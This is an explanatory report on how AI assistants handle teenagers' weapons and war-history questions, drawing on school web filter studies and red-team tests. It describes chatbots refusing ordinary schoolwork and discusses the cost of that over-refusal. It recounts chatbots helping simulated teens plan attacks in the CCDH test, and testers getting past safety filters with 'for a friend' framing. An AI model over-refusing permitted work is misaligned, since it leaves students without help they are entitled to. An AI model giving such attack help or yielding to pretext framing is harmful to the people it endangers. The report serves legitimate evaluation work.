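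No published study appears to have measured how often assistants refuse war or weapons homework when the user says they are under 18. Anyone who claims that teenagers can't get help with a history essay, or always can, is extrapolating from adults, soldiers or invented personas. OpenAI's October 2026 limits make this lack of evidence more important because they deliberately change answers for likely minors and could change more than the company intends.

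### What happened with school web filters

For decades, American schools have used software to restrict what students can read. The federal Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools that take certain internet subsidies to block obscene or harmful images. Most schools bought commercial filters, and many set them to block far more than the law requires.

#### Stricter settings

The clearest measurement comes from 2002. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, simulated teenagers' searches and ran the results through seven filters at different strengths:

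| Filter setting | Health sites blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

If a student's searches turn up 100 health sites and 100 pornographic ones, changing the filter from moderate to most restrictive blocks one more pornographic site and 19 more health sites. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a summary of the study KFF sponsored, concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research, but only below the strictest settings. Just one of the 20 school districts and library systems that the researchers polled chose the mildest setting, according to KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*.

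The filters' errors were concentrated in certain topics, which the averages don't show. Even at the mildest setting, filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found by searching for some terms related to sexuality, such as "condoms". Weapons filters could easily show the same pattern, with few errors overall but many on poison gas or drones.

The comparison with 2002 web filters holds best for choosing how strict to be. A company that keeps tightening a weapons filter will at some point start blocking more ordinary requests without catching many more dangerous ones, though nobody has published figures that show where that point is. The percentages don't apply to assistants, because a 2002 filter blocked whole websites, while an assistant can read the question and leave one sentence out of an answer.

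#### Blocked schoolwork

More recent evidence comes from The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), for which reporters obtained records from 16 school districts. The districts' filters had logged over 1.9 billion blocks in a month. In one Georgia district, the blocked videos included history lessons and an analysis of *Guernica*, Picasso's painting about the bombing of a Spanish town. Elsewhere, a high-school junior couldn't read analyses of the *Odyssey*.

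The 1.9 billion figure includes advertisements and single images that a student might never have noticed, so it is not a count of ruined assignments. Games and social media were among the most frequently blocked categories. The Markup's companion piece, *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024), explains that the reporters concentrated on blocked sites that could matter for education, health and safety. *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* describes WIRED's similar, earlier work with more than 117 million records from Albuquerque's schools. These investigations show that filters block real schoolwork, but they don't establish how often it happens.

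*Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (The Markup, 2025) reports a national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which about 70 percent of both teachers and high-school students thought school web filters got in the way of assignments. One 15-year-old regularly ran into blocks when she researched controversial topics for a debate class. One of her Spanish lessons also failed because every link the teacher had chosen was blocked.

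The burden may also be unequal. In the center's previous survey, 62 percent of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder, compared with 50 percent in other schools. A student with a phone and a home connection can quickly get around a school filter, but one whose only computer belongs to the school can't. A chatbot's refusals could have a similar effect, since richer families can more easily pay for another service or a tutor.

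Only three of the 16 districts let students appeal a block directly. "We should have a right to know what we're being protected from," the debate student told The Markup. A sixteen-year-old correctly placed in ChatGPT's teen setting is in a similar position, because age verification removes the setting only for adults.

### When schoolwork looks like a threat

Many schools also use monitoring software that alerts staff to what students search for or write. Because the software often flags research as dangerous, its use provides the best available evidence on students who feel accused.

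*GoGuardian*, a study by Maass, Barnett and Kelley for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, examined the records of one widely used product. The product flagged pages that contained the word "Nazi", and so flagged students who were researching the Second World War. In a California district with about 4,400 students, it flagged 9,387 website visits in six days of March 2023. Forty-four were visits to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's site. That is less than half a percent of the flags, most of which concerned things like games and videos, but a classroom assignment could easily account for all 44.

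Another company, Gaggle, has employees review flagged material before it alerts a school, but false alarms still get through. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle alerted schools in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of these to be false alarms. Over 200 of the false alarms, about one in six of all alerts, came from homework. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school that prevented even one suicide or act of violence might consider 200 awkward conversations about homework worthwhile.

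In Vancouver, Washington, the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged nearly 800 documents for threats of violence, according to The Hechinger Report. Many alerts were serious, but one student had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe, though "it can be a bit much". A staff member who receives alerts about guns, violence and bombs told the BHS Register, a student newspaper, that many come from health projects and a few have been real.

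A chatbot's refusal is usually much milder than being flagged by school monitoring software, because the assistant doesn't summon the student and in most cases no adult finds out. The monitoring cases are a closer guide to what happens when a company alerts parents or the police. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over a racist joke about killing people that she typed in a school chat. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

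Feeling watched can change behaviour even without an alert. An Oklahoma student told The Hechinger Report that after learning about the monitoring she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A student warned for an innocent question about nerve agents might likewise stop asking about them and write a thinner essay, without the teacher knowing why.

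### Missed chances to help

Blocking can also cut off a student looking for help. WIRED found in Albuquerque's records that filters had blocked an eighth-grader who searched for "suicide hotline" and a school counsellor who wanted to know who must report a suicide risk. An assistant could make the same mistake if a classifier stopped every message that mentioned a gun, including one from a teenager frightened by a parent's gun. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its October limits by keeping support and de-escalation available to teenagers.

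Monitoring has sometimes given schools a chance to help students. A former superintendent near Seattle told The Hechinger Report about a middle-school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that the monitoring software Gaggle would pass them to a staff member. This may be the best argument against a bare refusal, because a young person who mentions violence may be asking for something other than information, and a reply that ends the conversation gives them no reason to say what it is.

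It is hard to say how often such chances occur. In 2023 the research organization RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from AI monitoring in schools. Nobody has measured how many troubled teenagers leave a chatbot after a refusal.

### What students do after a refusal

The evidence on what students do after a refusal also comes from web filters. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's survey, three-quarters of teachers said students used workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet. One Missouri sophomore described finding a blocked document on her phone, emailing it to herself and opening it on her school laptop. She had recently done something similar for a project on *Jane Eyre*. A Vancouver counsellor said students also find a way round monitoring once they know they are being flagged.

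These students were looking for a particular page and eventually got it, so they mainly lost time. Someone whose question a chatbot has refused may not know what page to look for, and could end up with an encyclopedia, a worse chatbot or a video by someone selling survival gear. We can't tell from the teachers' answers how many students used workarounds or what they read. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used Grok to avoid OpenAI's limits, but that case doesn't show how honest students behave. A study that followed ordinary students after a refusal would answer much of this, but none seems to exist.

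### Asking a teacher or opening a textbook

People who favour strict answers can reasonably say that students managed without chatbots until a few years ago. A textbook explains trench warfare well, and a teacher can judge whether a question about grenades comes from curiosity or something worse. Students may also learn more by looking for an answer than by being given one. The technology chief of a Florida school district made a similar point about web filters, telling The Markup that modern ones categorize the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything.

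There may be more problems than the few requests suggest, since The Markup also found that many students and teachers had given up. Asking a teacher doesn't always help either. The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024) describes a class in which neither the students nor the teacher could open Emily Dickinson's letters because the district had blocked the Internet Archive. A textbook printed in 2022 covers the Somme but not November's talks in Geneva, and a history teacher may know no more than the student about how a radar-seeking drone works.

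For most questions, though, a single refusal probably wastes little time, and the total depends on how many there are. Suppose students ask a million harmless questions about war in a week and each refusal wastes ten minutes. At Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate of 0.23 percent, they would lose about 380 hours in total. If an assistant refused as often as the strictest filters of 2002 blocked health sites, they would lose 40,000 hours. Students would lose less time if the assistant gave a partial answer that suggested what to look up, instead of refusing outright.

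## How an answering policy could be tested

A tester can ask an assistant many questions and grade the replies to measure how often it refuses to help with schoolwork and how often it gives a teenager dangerous detail. Several groups have tested chatbots by posing as young users, but most counted only harmful answers and didn't check whether the chatbots would still answer history questions, such as one about the Battle of the Somme.

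### CCDH and CNN's *Killer Apps* test

The test closest to this subject, by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, came out in March 2026. Researchers posed as teenagers planning violence and asked ten chatbots about weapons and places to attack, according to CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and ran the tests in November and December 2025. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings.

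In each scenario, the researchers sent two messages that suggested a violent motive, followed by two requests for help. In an example from Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the user complains about bullies and asks about famous school shooters, then asks for a map of a particular high school and where to buy a gun. The researchers ran each scenario twice, which gave 72 graded replies per chatbot and 720 in all.

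About 75 percent of the replies gave practical help, and 12 percent discouraged the user. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more often than not. Perplexity helped every time, and Meta AI helped 97 percent of the time. ChatGPT helped 61 percent of the time, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a reprint of a Guardian report. Claude refused 49 of the 72 requests it received.

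OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. The Guardian doesn't report OpenAI's reasons, but the design has weaknesses. With only 72 replies, ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 72 percent, and the real uncertainty is greater because those replies came from just 18 scenarios. Four of the ten products, including Claude, required users to be 18, so their results don't show how a chatbot responds to an account known to belong to a minor. The researchers seem to have graded carefully, though. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which describes a later test, credits them with "extensive expert validation and human annotation".

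Every scenario contained a warning sign, which is a bigger limitation for this dispute. Supporters of strict answers, equal limits and case-by-case judgement would all want the assistant to stop helping in these scenarios, so the scores can't show which approach is better. When a tester asked Claude where to buy knives in Dublin, it refused because of "the clear pattern of your questions" rather than the user's age.

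CCDH's chief executive wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal", Security Management reported. That is a fair standard for these scenarios. But published accounts of the test don't describe a comparison in which someone asked about hunting rifles without first expressing hatred, so a chatbot that refused to discuss rifles with anyone would have done very well on the test.

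CCDH had earlier tested ChatGPT with accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, who asked about self-harm, eating disorders, alcohol and drugs. In slides on the group's research, Kaun (2026) reports that 43 percent of the prompts led to harmful answers. The testers easily got past the safety filters by saying a question was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". A test of weapons answers should therefore ask some questions both with and without the claim that they are for a school presentation.

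Kaun also reports that GPT-5 gave harmful content in 53 percent of its replies on these subjects and GPT-4 in 43 percent. OpenAI had found that safe-completion training made GPT-5 safer than an earlier model. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different questions, models and graders. But a company's score on its own test isn't enough to evaluate an answering policy.

### ChatGPT before and after the teen setting

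The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. It had tested teen accounts in July and early August 2026, and after August 18 it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. In total it tested more than 4,000 prompts.

Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But where clinical reviewers thought the user needed a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 percent. ChatGPT also scored below the institute's 95 percent pass mark on three of the five severe harms it applied to.

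OpenAI disputes the findings. After the tests, it disclosed that parental alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which could explain some of the missing alerts. Fowler replied that the testers had also seen failures well after those first hours. A before-and-after comparison has another weakness, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same weeks.

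The institute's executive summary doesn't mention weapons. Its main findings concern suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, emotional dependence and homework shortcuts, so they don't show whether the teen setting changed answers about war. The tests also came before OpenAI's October weapons limits.

One result matters for any future weapons test. Over a week, testers using accounts registered to adults sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts, mentioning things like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen setting, even after the testers wrote repeatedly that they were 13 and it replied with a remark about what people are like "at 13".

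*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found a similar gap in five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments with prompts suggesting different ages, mostly under 13. When the prompts stated a child's age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93 to 99 percent of the time. None of them blocked the child, though company policies barred users under 13. A tester therefore has to vary the account's registered age separately from the age suggested in the chat, because the model may respond to one and the filters to the other.

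### What child-safety benchmarks count as success

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models. Several benchmarks now cover children, and most reward refusal.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) contains 299 prompts in six categories, one of which is danger. Some are based on real chat logs from schools, in which students had asked about building a bomb and stabbing classmates. A model's score is the percentage of prompts it refuses. In one danger prompt, the user asks how to fix an electric socket that isn't working. A good answer would tell the child not to touch the socket and to fetch an adult, but the benchmark has only two labels, "refusal" and "unsafe compliance", so a grader might mark that answer as a failure.

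Khoo and colleagues also tried four sets of instructions for the model. One was to help 12-year-olds with maths and ignore anything irrelevant. A model could follow that instruction by refusing questions about the Somme as well as questions about bombs, so a high refusal rate there is weak evidence of how well it judges danger.

*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2025) tested eight model families with separate prompts for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *CAREBench* (2026) covers adults who try to exploit children as well as children who rely too much on a chatbot. When a prompt would make a risk to a child easier to act on, the benchmark counts an answer as appropriate if the model refuses, calms the situation or redirects the user.

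*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) comes closer to the question of age because it varies the user's profile. It tests models on requests whose answers are safe for most people but dangerous for a particular group, and a model passes by recognizing the danger and refusing. For example, advice on a strenuous diet might suit most adults but not someone with a heart condition. The test can show whether a model becomes more careful when it should, but not whether it becomes too careful when the user's profile makes no difference.

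*Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this reliance on refusal. The researchers interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbot replies to invented but realistic messages. The practitioners preferred replies that explained the risks, asked about the situation and directed the young person to someone they trust. A refusal can discourage a teenager who was already reluctant to ask for help. The study left out young people who want to hurt others, so it doesn't show that refusing a would-be attacker is a mistake.

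Two newer benchmarks are harder to pass by refusing. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) grades how well answers suit children aged 7 to 11, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each question appears with no sign of age, with hints that a child is speaking, and with an explicit age. Hints raised scores by 8.6 to 46.8 percent, and an explicit age raised them by a further 9.9 to 30.4 percent. The models could evidently adapt to a child, but the scores don't measure whether the answers kept the facts an adult would get.

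*SAFE-Teen* (2026), which deals with mental health, uses 22 criteria that clinicians helped to write, including whether the chatbot helps a teenager find support. Its scenarios come in matched versions that differ in one thing the teenager does. A test of weapons answers could use the same design.

A model that refused every question would get a perfect refusal score on *MinorBench* and would have avoided helping anyone in *Killer Apps*. The over-refusal tests would show that it refuses harmless questions too, but they don't compare teenagers with adults. No published test seems to measure, for both age groups, how often a model gives dangerous answers about weapons and how often it refuses to help with schoolwork.

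### Asking the same question twice

A better test would ask the same question in matched versions and change one thing at a time:

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| Account | Registered to an adult, or in the teen setting |
| Age cue in the chat | None, "for my tenth-grade class", "I'm 15", or "I teach tenth grade" |
| Purpose | None given, an essay, or a debate |
| Warning sign | None, or anger at a named but invented classmate |
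| Level of detail | 1 to 5 |

A tester could, for example, ask how a loitering munition finds its target, then ask again in a new conversation with "I'm 15" added. If only the first answer mentions radar sensors, the age cue is the likely reason. But models can give different answers to identical prompts, so the tester should repeat the pair and try many other questions before drawing a conclusion.

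The table allows 240 combinations for each subject, too many to test on every weapon. A tester could start with the pairs that separate the three positions, such as a teenager and an adult who both ask a level 4 question with no warning sign. The tester could also reword some questions in the English of a student still learning the language.

To compare policies, the tester should give one model three sets of instructions, one for each position. Otherwise a strict policy could score higher just because the company that uses it has a better model. The tester should also test the finished products, with their account settings and filters.

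New accounts are best for most pairs, because a warning sign in one conversation could affect the next. But the Youth AI Safety Institute received parental alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so some tests need accounts with a longer history. Some companies ban users or call the police over violent messages, so the tester should arrange the warning-sign conversations with the company beforehand, ideally without revealing which accounts will take part.

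#### Three measures

The *harmful-detail rate* is the share of dangerous requests for which the assistant gives practical detail it should have withheld. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of safe, legitimate requests that the assistant refuses or answers without the substance. The *teen–adult gap* is the difference in either rate between matched teen and adult versions of the same requests.

Three very simple assistants show why a test needs all of them:

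| Assistant | Harmful detail: teens | Harmful detail: adults | Over-refusal: teens | Over-refusal: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses likely minors, answers adults | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first two show no gap between teens and adults, but nobody would want to use either. The third would score very well on a child-safety test that counts only refusals.

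Level 4 answers need separate treatment because the three positions differ most there. If the tester decides in advance that all of these answers are harmful, the strict policy scores best by definition. The tester should instead report how often each group gets practical detail at level 4 and what kind, with safe storage and buying a gun in secret as separate categories.

#### Teachers and threat-assessment specialists

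History and computing teachers can judge whether an answer would help a student finish the assignment. For instance, they would notice if an essay plan on trench warfare never explained why attacks failed. Threat-assessment specialists, who judge for schools or the police whether someone poses a real danger, can decide whether a message was a warning sign and whether the reply was sensible.

Neither group should know which product an answer came from. For the over-refusal score, the teachers also shouldn't see the user's stated age, or they might excuse a thin answer because a teenager received it. At least two people should grade each answer independently because clinicians' judgements vary, as Cha and colleagues point out.

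Grading 4,300 answers takes 430 hours if two people each spend three minutes on every answer. Researchers therefore often use another model to grade, as Khoo and colleagues did, but small error rates matter when refusals are rare. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* reports 94 percent accuracy for its automatic labels. If a grader mislabeled 6 percent of refusals and 6 percent of other answers, it would report a refusal rate of about 10 percent for an assistant that really refused 5 percent of questions. People should check every answer that the automatic grader marks as a refusal and a random sample of the rest.

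#### Long conversations

Testing how an assistant handles a conversation like the robotics student's requires more than single questions. Arif and colleagues found that answer quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on their five-point scale during simulated conversations with children, and an assistant's limits on weapons answers could weaken in the same way.

A tester could place the same warning sign in the third message of one conversation and the thirtieth of another, and check whether the assistant stops helping both times. The test should also include long, harmless conversations, because an assistant might treat a student as suspicious after twenty questions about one war.

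Simulating a teenager makes long tests practical, but Cha and colleagues warn that machine-written prompts often sound as if adults wrote them. Teachers could supply anonymous questions from real classes, with the necessary permission.

*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, has tested how 11 chatbots handle users at risk of radicalization. A weapons test could also cover that risk, because a grader who looks only for weapons facts would miss the kind of encouragement that the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege.

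### How many questions a test needs

Suppose that an assistant refuses 5 percent of adults' harmless questions and 10 percent of teenagers'. A small test could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect a real difference 80 percent of the time, while accepting a 5 percent chance of finding one where none exists. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

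**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the size of the difference. Distinguishing a rate of 5 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 72 questions per group, which is how many replies CCDH had for each chatbot. Distinguishing 1 percent from 2 percent takes about 2,300 per group.

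Detecting a difference between 5 and 10 percent at each of the five levels takes 430 questions for teenagers and 430 for adults per level, or 4,300 in total. That is roughly the size of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test. Adding a warning-sign version of every question doubles the total to 8,600.

The 430 answers should come from 430 different questions. An assistant that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so asking 43 questions ten times each provides less information. If the correlation between repeated answers is 0.5, those 430 answers contain only about as much information as 78 independent ones.

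Asking each question twice, once as a teenager and once as an adult, can reduce the number of questions needed. If the assistant refuses the teenager every question it refuses the adult, plus another 5 percent of all the questions, about 160 matched pairs are enough to detect the difference. A test should include more pairs than that, because real models are less consistent.

### Results that would favour each position

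The three positions predict different patterns:

| Position | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Stricter answers for likely minors | Assistants often miss warning signs or believe false stories, and a teen rule removes level 4 detail without costing students much at levels 1 to 3 |
| The same limits at every age | One set of limits keeps harmful detail rare for everyone, and adding a teen rule mainly increases over-refusal |
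| Judgement of each request | The assistant reacts reliably to warning signs, ignores age when it doesn't matter, and treats reworded questions alike |

For example, if a teen rule cut the share of level 4 answers with misusable detail from 30 to 5 percent and raised over-refusal at level 2 from 2 to 3 percent, the result would favor the strict view. If over-refusal at level 2 rose to 20 percent instead, one in five students with a question like the tenth-grader's would not get an answer, and supporters of equal limits would have the better case.

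The results could also favour different positions at different levels. If an assistant judged debate questions well but accepted any hunting story at level 4, a company could reasonably let it use judgement on debate questions and give it a fixed rule at level 4.

A test result applies only to the version tested. Google answered CCDH by saying that the tested model no longer powered Gemini, and a company can say the same about any test that nobody repeats. Testers should repeat the questions after each major update and keep some of them secret so that companies can't train their models to pass.

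### What only the companies know

An outside tester chooses the questions, so the test can't measure how often real teenagers ask them. OpenAI could count the weapons questions from accounts in the teen setting, then calculate what share ChatGPT refused or partly answered and what share of those refusals reviewers later judged to be mistakes. It could also check what users did next. A user who immediately asks the same question more clearly probably still wants an answer, but OpenAI couldn't tell from its records whether a user who left then asked a teacher or another chatbot, such as Grok.

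The Community Safety Report that OpenAI has promised for early 2027 could include these figures. It would be most useful if it separated minors from adults and showed how often age prediction mistook one for the other in each direction, how many police referrals involved minors, and how many referrals proved unfounded. If it gives only the number of dangerous requests ChatGPT blocked, it will have the same problem as the refusal benchmarks, because more blocking will always look better.

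OpenAI could also test the October limits during its rollout by giving them to a random half of teen accounts for a month and comparing refusals, complaints and repeated questions between the halves. It could also compare verified users just before and just after their 18th birthdays to see what the teen setting changes, since people change little from one month to the next.

Even company data probably can't show whether a policy prevents school attacks. American schools have had only about two active shooter incidents a year. If a policy halved that number, researchers would need more than 20 years of data from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably.
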